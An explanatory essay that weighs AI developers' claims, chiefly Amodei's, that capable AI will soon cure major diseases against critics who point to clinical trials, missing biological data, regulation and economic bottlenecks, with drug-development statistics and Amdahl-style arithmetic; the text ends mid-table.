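# Will smarter AI models solve medicine and other major problems without deliberate problem framing?

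## The question and how a treatment reaches patients

Companies that build large AI models say that more capable models will cure major diseases and ease other long-standing problems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in September 2025 that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, nearly every AI chief executive talks this way. Critics answer that even with a capable model, somebody has to pick the problem, say what would count as solving it, gather the data, and build the institutions that test a solution and get it to people.

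In July 2026, Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and works on clinical trial regulation, wrote in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) that AI may not solve what most people care about, including medicine, "unless we think about those problems clearly". A few weeks later Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded part of the point. He wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Amodei thought that most people would take an advertisement about curing cancer for a deception, and that only an actual cure would win them over. He also spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*.

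By November Amodei was making forecasts again, saying in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Marcus (2026) collected similar replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus is a severe critic of the AI companies, so his collection is not a fair sample of medical opinion, but it includes two enthusiasts for AI in medicine. Eric Topol, a medical researcher, also said "impossible". Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the forecast unlikely because so much of biology remains unmapped and proving treatments in randomised human trials is the slow part.

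### Capability, benefit and framing

A model's capability is what it can do on the tasks people give it, and researchers usually measure it with tests that have checkable answers. A real-world benefit is a measured improvement in people's lives, such as longer survival, less illness or better learning. Much of the dispute is about how far capability leads to real-world benefits.

AI models in late 2026 are very capable. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month earlier, OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science about which problems are hard. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, noted that the refutation came with a software-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The evaluator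 METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Models still have trouble with messier work. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

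Nothing like this has happened to the supply of medicines. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that the industry's overall success rate held steady in 2025 while development times grew to match the longest of the past decade. Those figures predate the strongest models, and a drug that reached patients in 2025 began its trials years before anyone could have used them. The figures do show that drug development runs on a different timescale from mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. Finding out whether a drug prolongs life requires giving it to people and waiting.

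The third term, problem framing, covers the work between having a capable model and benefiting from it: choosing which problem to work on, defining what counts as solving it, and arranging the data, tests and delivery that a solution needs.

Cancer researchers have to choose a narrower problem than "cure cancer" before anyone can work on it, such as why one type of tumour stops responding to one drug. Cancer is more than 200 diseases in different cells and organs, and a cure might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell therapy. As Transformer pointed out, the developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a much clearer problem. They had a large, clean set of known structures, they knew the output they wanted, and laboratories already had ways to check it.

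Defining success is hard in a different way. Patients with osteoporosis, a bone-thinning disease that mainly affects women after menopause, want fewer broken bones, so a trial can use fractures as its endpoint, the outcome it measures to decide whether a treatment works. But fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so such a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and three to five years, according to Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. A trial can instead measure bone density, which changes sooner. Density is then a surrogate endpoint, an early marker used in place of the outcome people care about, and someone has to show that it predicts fractures well enough to replace them as the endpoint.

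A rare genetic disease in a single child is the clearest example of why data, tests and delivery matter. Doctors saved an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy that scientists had designed for him alone. The scientists know how to do it again, but Teslo reports that they still cannot easily treat the next child because manufacturing is too expensive, partly due to regulatory requirements.

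### Three claims that people run together

Baby KJ's case supports the claim that intelligence is not the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process. Cleverer gene editing would do little for the next child while the therapy remains too expensive to make. A model might help cut that cost, in which case intelligence would matter at a different step. Teslo herself claims only that intelligence is *often* not the *main* bottleneck.

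Alzheimer's disease fits that claim badly. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* reports that companies and universities reached a verdict on 230 compounds in trials from 2002 to 2012, and that regulators approved one. Most of the others did no better than a placebo or proved too toxic. Faster trials would only have revealed these failures sooner. The field lacked a compound that worked and, more fundamentally, an understanding of the disease. Better reasoning might well supply some of that understanding, but it is hard to say how much, because part of what is missing is data from living patients, which reasoning alone can't provide.

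Yet Alzheimer's also supports the weaker claim that capability is not sufficient. Even if a model identified the cause of the disease tomorrow and designed the right molecule, someone would still have to manufacture it, give it to patients and follow them to see whether their memory declined. Intelligence can be the scarcest input to a process without being the only one needed. Critics sometimes treat this as proof that intelligence hardly matters, while enthusiasts who refute that stronger claim sometimes write as if nothing else is needed.

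Whether humans must do the framing is a separate question. Some drug companies already give part of it to AI. Among the AI-supported drug programmes that Roland describes, some use AI to find the biological mechanism a drug should act on, and a smaller number use it to decide which disease or group of patients a molecule should treat. The molecules still go through trials like any others, so capability remains insufficient even where people no longer do all the framing. These programmes are weak evidence about what a future system could do unaided, because people set the companies' goals and still sign off on the trials. But they do show that "someone must frame the problem" is a different claim from "a human must frame the problem". Teslo's sentence about thinking clearly commits her only to the first.

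### From biological target to patient

Researchers developing a new drug usually start with a biological target, which is a molecule in the body, often a protein, that they believe plays a part in the disease. They look for a compound that acts on the target, then test it in cells and in animals. The value of these tests depends on their predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory, animal or computer test predicts what a treatment does in patients. Predictive validity is often poor. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that animal tests reveal only 19 per cent of serious side effects in humans. Several of the authors have a stake in this conclusion because they work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives.

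Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose, typically in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, according to the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference. Phase II looks for early signs of an effect in people who have the disease. Phase III is the large test for approval, in which doctors compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it usually has 300 to 3,000 participants and lasts one to four years. Phase III also reveals rarer side effects, because more people take the drug for longer. The company then submits everything it has learned to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug.

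Two sources give figures on how long each stage lasts and how many candidates pass it. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, built a model from US data for 2000 to 2018, which supplies the stage lengths and trial sizes below. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from a commercial database.

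| Stage | Average length | People per trial | Pass rate in the 2000–2018 model | Pass rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | none | 68% | no figure |
| Phase I | 28 months | 51 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34 months | 235 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38 months | 630 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 months | none | 88% | 92% |

A drug entering human trials has a 12.5 per cent chance of approval on the older figures and a 6.7 per cent chance on the newer ones, calculated by multiplying the pass rates from Phase I onwards. The commonly quoted figure, one in ten, lies between them. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the newer database follows 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, so a drug that fails in two diseases and succeeds in a third counts as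 two failures. But the rate has also fallen within that database, from 10.4 per cent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Norstella attributes the fall to companies moving on to harder diseases and into more crowded markets. The chance of approval also varies widely by disease. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at about 18 per cent for blood disorders and 4 per cent for cancer, counting from the start of animal tests.

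Phase II, where a compound first has to help patients, has the lowest pass rate of any stage. The reasons companies give for failures are consistent with this. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of failures in trials to biology, such as a lack of effect or harmful effects, and the rest to commercial or undisclosed reasons.

The stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their lengths. In the model of Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug takes about seven years from the start of Phase I to approval, and nearly ten from the start of animal tests. More recent data show longer times. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median for the clinical part alone at ten years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, blames slow patient enrolment, long trials and idle time between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global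 R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that this idle time had grown by three months. At the median pace, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day of Amodei's video would win approval in November 2036, at the end of his decade. Half of drugs would be faster, but any drug on this schedule would have to exist already.

Before an approved drug can help anyone, a company must make it at a consistent quality and at a price that somebody will pay, doctors must prescribe it, and patients must take it, which they do less reliably when it is expensive. Of the 79 new medicines that companies launched worldwide in 2025, 30 went on sale only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute. Approval also does not guarantee that the company will survive. Teslo gives the example of Adaptimmune, which brought two therapies for rare cancers to market and then struggled to stay in business because they had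 cost so much to develop.

Estimates of that cost differ mainly in what they include. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate direct spending on one successful drug at $173 million. Adding losses on failed candidates raises the estimate to $516 million, and also adding the return that investors forgo while they wait raises it to $879 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) makes the same two adjustments for 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. It reports a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion, which is higher because a few drugs were very expensive. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives a 2025 average of $2.67 billion, including failures, for the 20 companies with the largest research budgets, up from $2.23 billion the year before.

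By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, failure and waiting account for about four fifths of the cost of developing a drug. An AI model that picked better candidates would therefore save a great deal of money even if every trial took as long as it does now. The big companies had not seen that saving by 2025. In Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, Colin Terry, a partner at the firm, said that AI had yet to cut costs or speed up development across the industry, and that spending on it had probably helped raise the cost per drug.

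## What AI developers and their critics argue

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the fullest statement of the developers' case. He expects a superior AI to add a lot despite shortages of data and social obstacles, though not to transform the world within days. He expects its effect to vary from field to field, and he puts medicine among the fields with the most to gain.

Amodei's forecasts start from what he calls powerful AI, a system that reasons better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. It could direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and it would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects the great medical gains in the five to ten years after such a system exists. In 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*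 that it was probably a year or two away, so the five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's central idea, the marginal returns to intelligence, comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei wants people to ask how much a task speeds up or improves when intelligence increases and all else stays fixed. Jones (2025) has since built an economic model around this question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Amodei lists five things that can keep the returns to intelligence low.

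| Limiting factor | Amodei's illustration | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them | New instruments, such as a bigger particle accelerator |
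| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are | Little in general; in biology, tools that isolate or control a single process |
| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | A better trial system, or places where trials involve less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

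Most of his optimism is in the third column. He thinks these factors will hold back even a very intelligent system in the short run, but that over time the system can build things that weaken them, so that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". He leaves open how fast this would happen and in what order.

One difficulty for this argument is that ways around a limit are often subject to the same limit. Suppose an AI system invents a test on cultured cells that could replace a year of animal experiments. Before anyone relies on the test, researchers have to compare its results with what happens in animals or patients, and that comparison would be no faster than before. The test would therefore speed up work on later drugs but not on the first few. Amodei allows for this, since he expects the limits to hold at first, but the delay matters a great deal in a forecast that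 covers only five to ten years.

### The virtual biologist

Biologists have often objected that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better. Amodei thinks they misunderstand his proposal, which is for a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do. It would choose and design experiments and run them through laboratory robots, or tell people which ones to run, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. It would also invent new measurement methods.

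Amodei then argues that a small number of discoveries, most of them tools, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that biologists make about one a year. His examples include CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes in living organisms, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, the 50 to 100 discoveries he would otherwise expect over 50 to 100 years would take five to ten. He calls this a "compressed 21st century".

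He does not put the speedup much above tenfold, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He can imagine a thousand years of progress in a decade, but he is very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one year.

Amodei's calculation works only if the rest of biology speeds up too. If the big discoveries drive half of all progress and the other half continues at today's pace, making those discoveries ten times as often speeds up the whole field by a factor of 5.5. Amodei says everything else in medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries, but he gives little support for this.

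His cancer figures have a similar gap. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and he thinks a reduction of 95 per cent or more is possible. At 2 per cent a year, the rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and would take 148 years to fall by 95 per cent. Even compressing a full century of progress would therefore not be enough unless AI also improved on the historical trend.

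Amodei gives several reasons to think that the returns to intelligence are high for big discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Scientists could often have made them earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

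This last argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers confirmed only in 2007 that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses, after others had matched its DNA sequences to those of viruses. Few viral sequences were known in the 1980s, so some of the delay was a wait for data. Amodei also mentions messenger RNA vaccines, whose inventor had the idea but struggled for years to win support from funders and employers. A virtual biologist with the same idea could have met the same refusals, unless it also decided what to fund.

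The virtual biologist would also need a way to carry out physical experiments. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory biology because the work calls for many small adjustments in response to faint signals. He thinks superintelligence combined with better hardware could make autonomous laboratories more realistic. Transformer estimates that robots are years, if not decades, away from being able to handle newborn mice or feel that an electrode has gone in wrongly. People could do that work under an AI system's direction, as Amodei suggests, but the number of trained people would then limit how fast it could go.

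Amodei is less confident about what AI will achieve outside medicine. He doubts that AI can address poverty and inequality as well as it can invent technology, because economies involve so many human constraints. He hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and describes 20 per cent annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy.

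### Other developers, and a concession about regulators

Other developers have said less about how the cures would come about. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might conquer all disease in as little as ten years, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (Zhao [赵], 2026). Altman began his remark about cancer and ten gigawatts with "maybe" and made it conditional on AI continuing to improve as OpenAI expects. For scale, AI data centres worldwide already use about 30 gigawatts, according to Transformer. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said at a White House briefing in 2025 that AI could lead to a cancer vaccine designed within 48 hours (Fortune, 2026). His estimate covers the design of the vaccine, the part AI can most plausibly speed up, but not the years of testing needed to find out whether it works.

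A stronger argument for the developers' view than any of these forecasts is that AI could supply more expert attention, which is scarce in medicine. The magazine The Argument says that with thousands of superintelligent scientists, every rare disease could get the effort that now goes only to common ones. This argument does not depend on an AI system being cleverer than the best human scientist, because having many more good scientists would be enough.

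In his June 2026 essay, Amodei concedes that without reform of drug regulation, "AI will simply jam or overload this system". His earlier essay only hinted at this. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates for regulators to review, including entirely new types of therapy and drugs for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. Regulators built their procedures for a slower flow of drugs that often fail. Amodei argues that more effective drugs would speed some things up by themselves, because a large effect shows up in a smaller trial. He also wants agencies to start writing standards now for accepting computer simulations in place of some tests.

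Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar appeal in August 2026, asking the US government to streamline how regulators test and approve treatments. He and Amodei both argue that a capable model will not be enough and that legislators and officials have to act in advance. Critics base much of their position on the same point, though they disagree with Amodei about which reforms would help.

### Does more knowledge bring more cures?

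Several critics argue from history. Teslo, for example, points to Eroom's law, the finding that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending fell for decades even as scientific tools became far more powerful. She argues that if medicine's problem were a lack of raw scientific capability, the number should have risen.

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who has run clinical trials and founded companies, makes a related argument about cancer in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet approvals of new drugs did not greatly increase. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill in 2011, about 20 per cent of patients survived for five years, and fourteen years later 21.9 per cent did.

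Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar argument about science as a whole. Researchers published roughly 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while progress, by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor consider, stayed level or slowed. They worry that AI will add more papers without removing whatever is slowing progress.

These comparisons use the growth of knowledge as a proxy for the growth of intelligence, which Teslo acknowledges is rough. A paper can add to knowledge without making anyone better at reasoning. If Amodei is right that a few ingenious people make most of the important discoveries, then a 500-fold increase in papers is weak evidence of what a thousand more such people would do. But the record is strong evidence against the cruder hope that more research output of the usual kind will lead to more treatments.

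The record is also less bleak than the critics suggest. Oesophageal cancer is one of the deadliest cancers, while Amodei's figure of 2 per cent a year covers all cancers together. Teslo herself notes that the decline behind Eroom's law seems to have eased in the past decade. One reason she gives is that companies turned to cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence. Another is that genetics improved predictive validity. In that case, a better understanding of biology made drug development more productive, as Amodei would predict.

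### Limits outside the laboratory

Javorsky thinks progress toward curing cancer is limited more by systems than by intelligence. She writes that AI does best where the rules are complete, success is objective and feedback is instant, as in chess. Cancer in a patient's body meets none of these conditions, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. She proposes asking of every problem whether a lack of intelligence is holding it back and, if so, whether existing AI could already supply what is missing. Amodei wants people to ask nearly the same question about marginal returns. For cancer, Javorsky answers that existing AI already helps with drug discovery, predicting toxic effects and running trials, and that the main obstacles are institutional.

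Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer summary* describes health care as a coordination failure. Hospitals, insurers and drug companies can all see the system failing, but none can escape by acting alone. Even an AI system that understood this perfectly would not give any of them a reason to go first. Javorsky does think that AI tools could help align their incentives.

Her complaint about money is less convincing. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But investors who lost interest in AI would not necessarily fund cancer research instead. She is more convincing when she says that biotechnology companies now struggle to raise funds while AI companies do not.

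Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani take an approach similar to Javorsky's in *Hard Drugs*, a podcast from Works in Progress and the funder Open Philanthropy. They follow a drug from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery, and ask at each stage where AI could save time and where biology, data or economics would prevent it from doing so. Looking at each stage matters because a discovery can remove one delay but leave the next in place, as in baby KJ's case.

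Narayanan and Kapoor describe another delay, which begins once a technology works. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI use to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

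Amodei thinks medicine is an exception. He says drugs are slow to develop, but people generally use them once they exist, unlike nuclear power. This is roughly true of vaccines and antibiotics in rich countries, but less true of the many new medicines that companies sell only in China.

Some AI developers also doubt that a lack of medical AI is holding medicine back, but for a very different reason from Javorsky's. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the world economy is too small to support transformative medicine. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work in general, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Even so, their position shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still think that applying it to medical research is the wrong priority.

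### If biology itself is the limit

Teslo and other reformers want more and faster human trials. Jason Locasale, a biochemist who studies metabolism, objects that researchers understand biology too poorly to know what to test, and that this is the real limit rather than trial rules. If he is right, faster trials would mostly produce failures sooner, as they would have for Alzheimer's disease.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that researchers understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the human body (Stenlund, *Novartis vd*, 2026). He said AI models learn to predict language and programming much better because people understand a much larger share of them. Nobody can measure what fraction of biology is understood, so the 5 per cent is a figure of speech, but Narasimhan's company depends on predicting what drugs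 will do, and most of its predictions are wrong.

Marcus agrees with Javorsky about incentives but thinks she underrates a technical problem. In *F Cancer*, he argues that beating cancer will take both institutional change and deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. He quotes Ricks of Eli Lilly, who said in early 2026 that general AI models were "not particularly good" at questions in biology and chemistry because they had learned from human language. Ricks was describing models older than those now in use, so his remark is weak evidence about what current models can do. But Marcus does not need it for his broader argument that giving fluent answers about biology is different from predicting what a molecule will do in a patient.

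Critics who blame medicine's slow progress on ignorance of biology concede part of the developers' case, because they treat the main problem as scientific, and Amodei expects intelligence to help most with scientific problems. Marcus even says that better AI is part of the cure and doubts only that the companies are building the right kind. These critics have to explain why AI that worked like a million tireless biologists would not reduce that ignorance, whereas reformers who blame regulation can argue that the models are aimed at the wrong problem.

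The usual explanation is missing data. Transformer explains that researchers studying why a tumour stopped responding to a drug take a sample, but measuring what is inside the cells kills them, so researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve. Old records are often little help. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, says researchers have piles of data that they do not know how to clean up or categorise. A smarter model would get more out of each sample and choose better samples to take, but it could not use measurements that nobody has made.

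Teslo makes a similar argument for her own side, that trials in people produce the human data models would have to learn from. Her position is closer to Locasale's than their quarrel suggests, because if understanding biology requires evidence from patients, faster trials are one way to understand it.

### How much faster, according to Novartis

Narasimhan, unlike most people in this debate, has given forecasts that outsiders could check. Novartis finds that AI helps most in the laboratory stage before human trials. This stage takes about four years, and AI could shorten it by up to two. He expects that within a decade AI will cut average drug development time from twelve years to eight. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8 to 12 per cent.

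These would be big gains for a drug company. At 8 per cent, Novartis needs twelve or thirteen candidates for each drug that succeeds, and at 12 per cent it would need about eight. With the same number of candidates entering trials, 50 per cent more drugs would reach patients, and each would take a third less time. These gains are still far smaller than Amodei's tenfold increase, but the two men are measuring different things. Amodei is counting fundamental discoveries, and a single good one could lead to treatments for a disease that no existing candidate treats.

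According to Zhao, Narasimhan described his disagreement with the AI industry as one about how long it will take to fill the gaps in biological knowledge. He said that if researchers could convince regulators that they can confidently predict how a drug will behave in the body, regulators might relax their requirements, and AI could then speed up development considerably. For now, he said, animal and human tests remain unavoidable. This is Amodei's argument about working around limits, but with a longer timeline.

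The forecasts from Amodei, Hassabis and Narasimhan are the judgements of three executives and are not evidence of what medical researchers in general expect. All three run organisations that gain or lose depending on what others believe about AI.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic sells AI to the industry Amodei expects to transform. In September 2026 the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk agreed to use Anthropic's Claude Science, as Jensen reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (2026). Zhao reports that Anthropic is also buying small biotechnology companies and building laboratories to develop drugs itself, so it would profit from the lighter regulation Amodei recommends. On the day of the stock market listing, Amodei repeated that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of medical progress into ten years. Hassabis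 founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $5 billion in November 2026 and counts Novartis among its partners.

Narasimhan has interests on both sides. As a director of Anthropic, he has a reason to praise AI, so his doubts about it carry more weight. But he also leads a drug company, which would look less necessary if AI firms could develop drugs alone. Scientists at some large drug companies already say that decades of experience and data give them an advantage over firms like Anthropic, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026).

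The critics have less money at stake, but they are not neutral. Teslo's own work is more important if trials are the bottleneck. Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the promise of a cancer cure is one of the best arguments for building it. Marcus has argued for years that language models lack essential parts of intelligence, and a cure from such a model would embarrass him. These interests are a reason to give more weight to what each critic concedes, though they don't make the critics' arguments wrong.

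### Where the disagreement lies

The claim that capable AI will cure most diseases within about a decade, without anyone deliberately framing the problems, depends on six premises.

| Premise | Developers | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will soon reason about science at least as well as the best researchers | Accept | Teslo and Javorsky argue that their case holds even if this is true; Marcus doubts that present methods will get there |
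| 2. Better reasoning speeds up the discovery of tools and drug candidates | Accept; Amodei guesses tenfold | Mostly accept, with smaller numbers |
| 3. Progress also needs data, time and tests in people | Accept | Accept |
| 4. AI can help to loosen those other limits | Accept | Mostly accept; Javorsky and Teslo add that institutions must change too |
| 5. The limits will yield fast enough to fit a century of progress into a decade | Amodei accepts | Reject |
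| 6. The right problems, measures and reforms will emerge without deliberate effort | Amodei accepts this for much of research and rejects it for drug regulation and global poverty | Reject |

The developers and critics discussed here all accept that intelligence is not the only limit on medicine, though much of the public argument is about that question. They disagree about how quickly the other limits will be overcome and whether anyone will frame the problems unprompted.

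On speed, Amodei has a harder case to make than his critics, because his timetable leaves little room for delays. AI could help validate surrogate endpoints, for instance, but Transformer points out that the data would have to come from trials running at their current pace. Amodei also thinks that trials of very effective drugs could take about a year, which Teslo disputes. The critics' case would be much weaker if AI predictions of how drugs behave in patients improved sharply, since that would address both the ignorance of biology and the length of trials.

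Amodei's position on framing is less clear, because he gives part of the job to AI. If a virtual biologist can run a research programme, it can presumably notice that a question is badly posed and choose a better one. Some of his own examples suggest that this will not always be enough. He writes that the most important need for slowing ageing may be reliable, "non-Goodhart-able" markers of ageing. This refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. A drug could improve a blood test that usually goes with youth without extending anyone's life. Somebody, or some system, has to decide what counts as slower ageing before a search for treatments can succeed.

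Other choices are political or financial rather than scientific. One AI developer told Teslo that AI will soon be persuasive enough to overcome political resistance, but persuasion would not remove the financial problem in two cases that Marcus takes from Javorsky. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company can develop an excellent one and sell very little of it. The drug tanespimycin was hard to manufacture and had little time left on its patent, which made further investment hard to justify. A virtual biologist could have recommended continuing the research, but someone would still have had to fund it.

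## Economic models of progress with slow steps

Developers and critics disagree most about how quickly the slow parts of medicine can speed up, and some of that disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The whole job then goes S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time the unchanged work takes, and the second is the time the faster work takes, both as fractions of the original total. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer becomes when one part of it speeds up.

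For example, if a drug programme lasts 12 years and 4 of them come before human trials, p is one third. If AI does that early work ten times faster, the programme takes 8.4 years and is 1.43 times faster overall. If AI does the early work instantly, the programme still takes 8 years, which is 1.5 times faster overall but less than five months shorter than with the tenfold speedup.

The same arithmetic can be used to check forecasts. Narasimhan of Novartis thinks AI could take up to two years off the laboratory stage and cut the total from twelve years to eight. At least two of the four years saved would therefore have to come from trials and regulatory review. Making a programme ten times faster would require p to be at least 0.9, so AI would have to speed up all but about one of the original twelve years.

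The formula applies to sequential steps, but some steps in drug development overlap. It also gives the length of a programme without accounting for whether the drug works.

### Inputs that cannot replace each other

Economists call two inputs complements when having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if software summarises every paper in a second, someone still has to do the pipetting.

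The harmonic mean is a simple way to represent strong complements. For two inputs a and b, it is 2 / (1/a + 1/b). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Raising one input to 100 raises output only to 1.98, and output approaches 2 as that input grows without limit. With an ordinary average, the same increase would raise output to 50.5, and there would be no ceiling. So a forecast about superintelligence can depend heavily on which kind of average describes research.

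*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones, including many services, take up more of it. In the paper's model, producing new ideas involves many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The paper focuses on the case where these tasks are complements, so the weakest one limits the total output of ideas.

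In this model, AI's effect on growth depends on how automation proceeds. If machines take over some research tasks and then stop, the economy ends up richer, but in the standard case its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because researchers are still scarce in the remaining tasks. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, growth is permanently faster, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every task, growth can accelerate without limit, so the last few tasks have a disproportionate effect on growth.

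One of the three economists, Charles Jones, returns to this point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), writing that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth accelerates. One of his examples of a remaining weak link is that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. This decision is part of problem framing, and in a weak-link model it would become more of a bottleneck as AI took over the other tasks. If AI also learned to choose hypotheses well, this weak link would disappear. The model does not determine which of these will happen.

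Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that could remain even after complete automation. Discoveries may get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and more capable researchers don't increase the number there are to find. Physical laws may also limit how much an essential step can improve. As a warning, they cite computing, which became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth.

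Whole-economy models can mislead about medicine, though. Coey (2025) points out that under cost disease, large parts of the economy can change radically while total growth stays modest. A cure for a common cancer would be an enormous benefit even if it did not show up in national income. For medicine, it is more useful to ask how the tasks within medical research depend on one another.

### Jones's model of a research field

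Benjamin Jones, another of the three, built his 2025 model to answer that question for one field at a time. He asks how fast an outcome, such as survival with a particular cancer, improves under a fixed research budget. The rate depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks complement one another.

In Jones's main examples, the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, and machines, from computers to microscopes, account for a third of research spending. The table shows how much faster progress could go if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it did. Jones does not list the figure for half of human tasks, but it follows from his formula.

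| What infinitely capable AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times |
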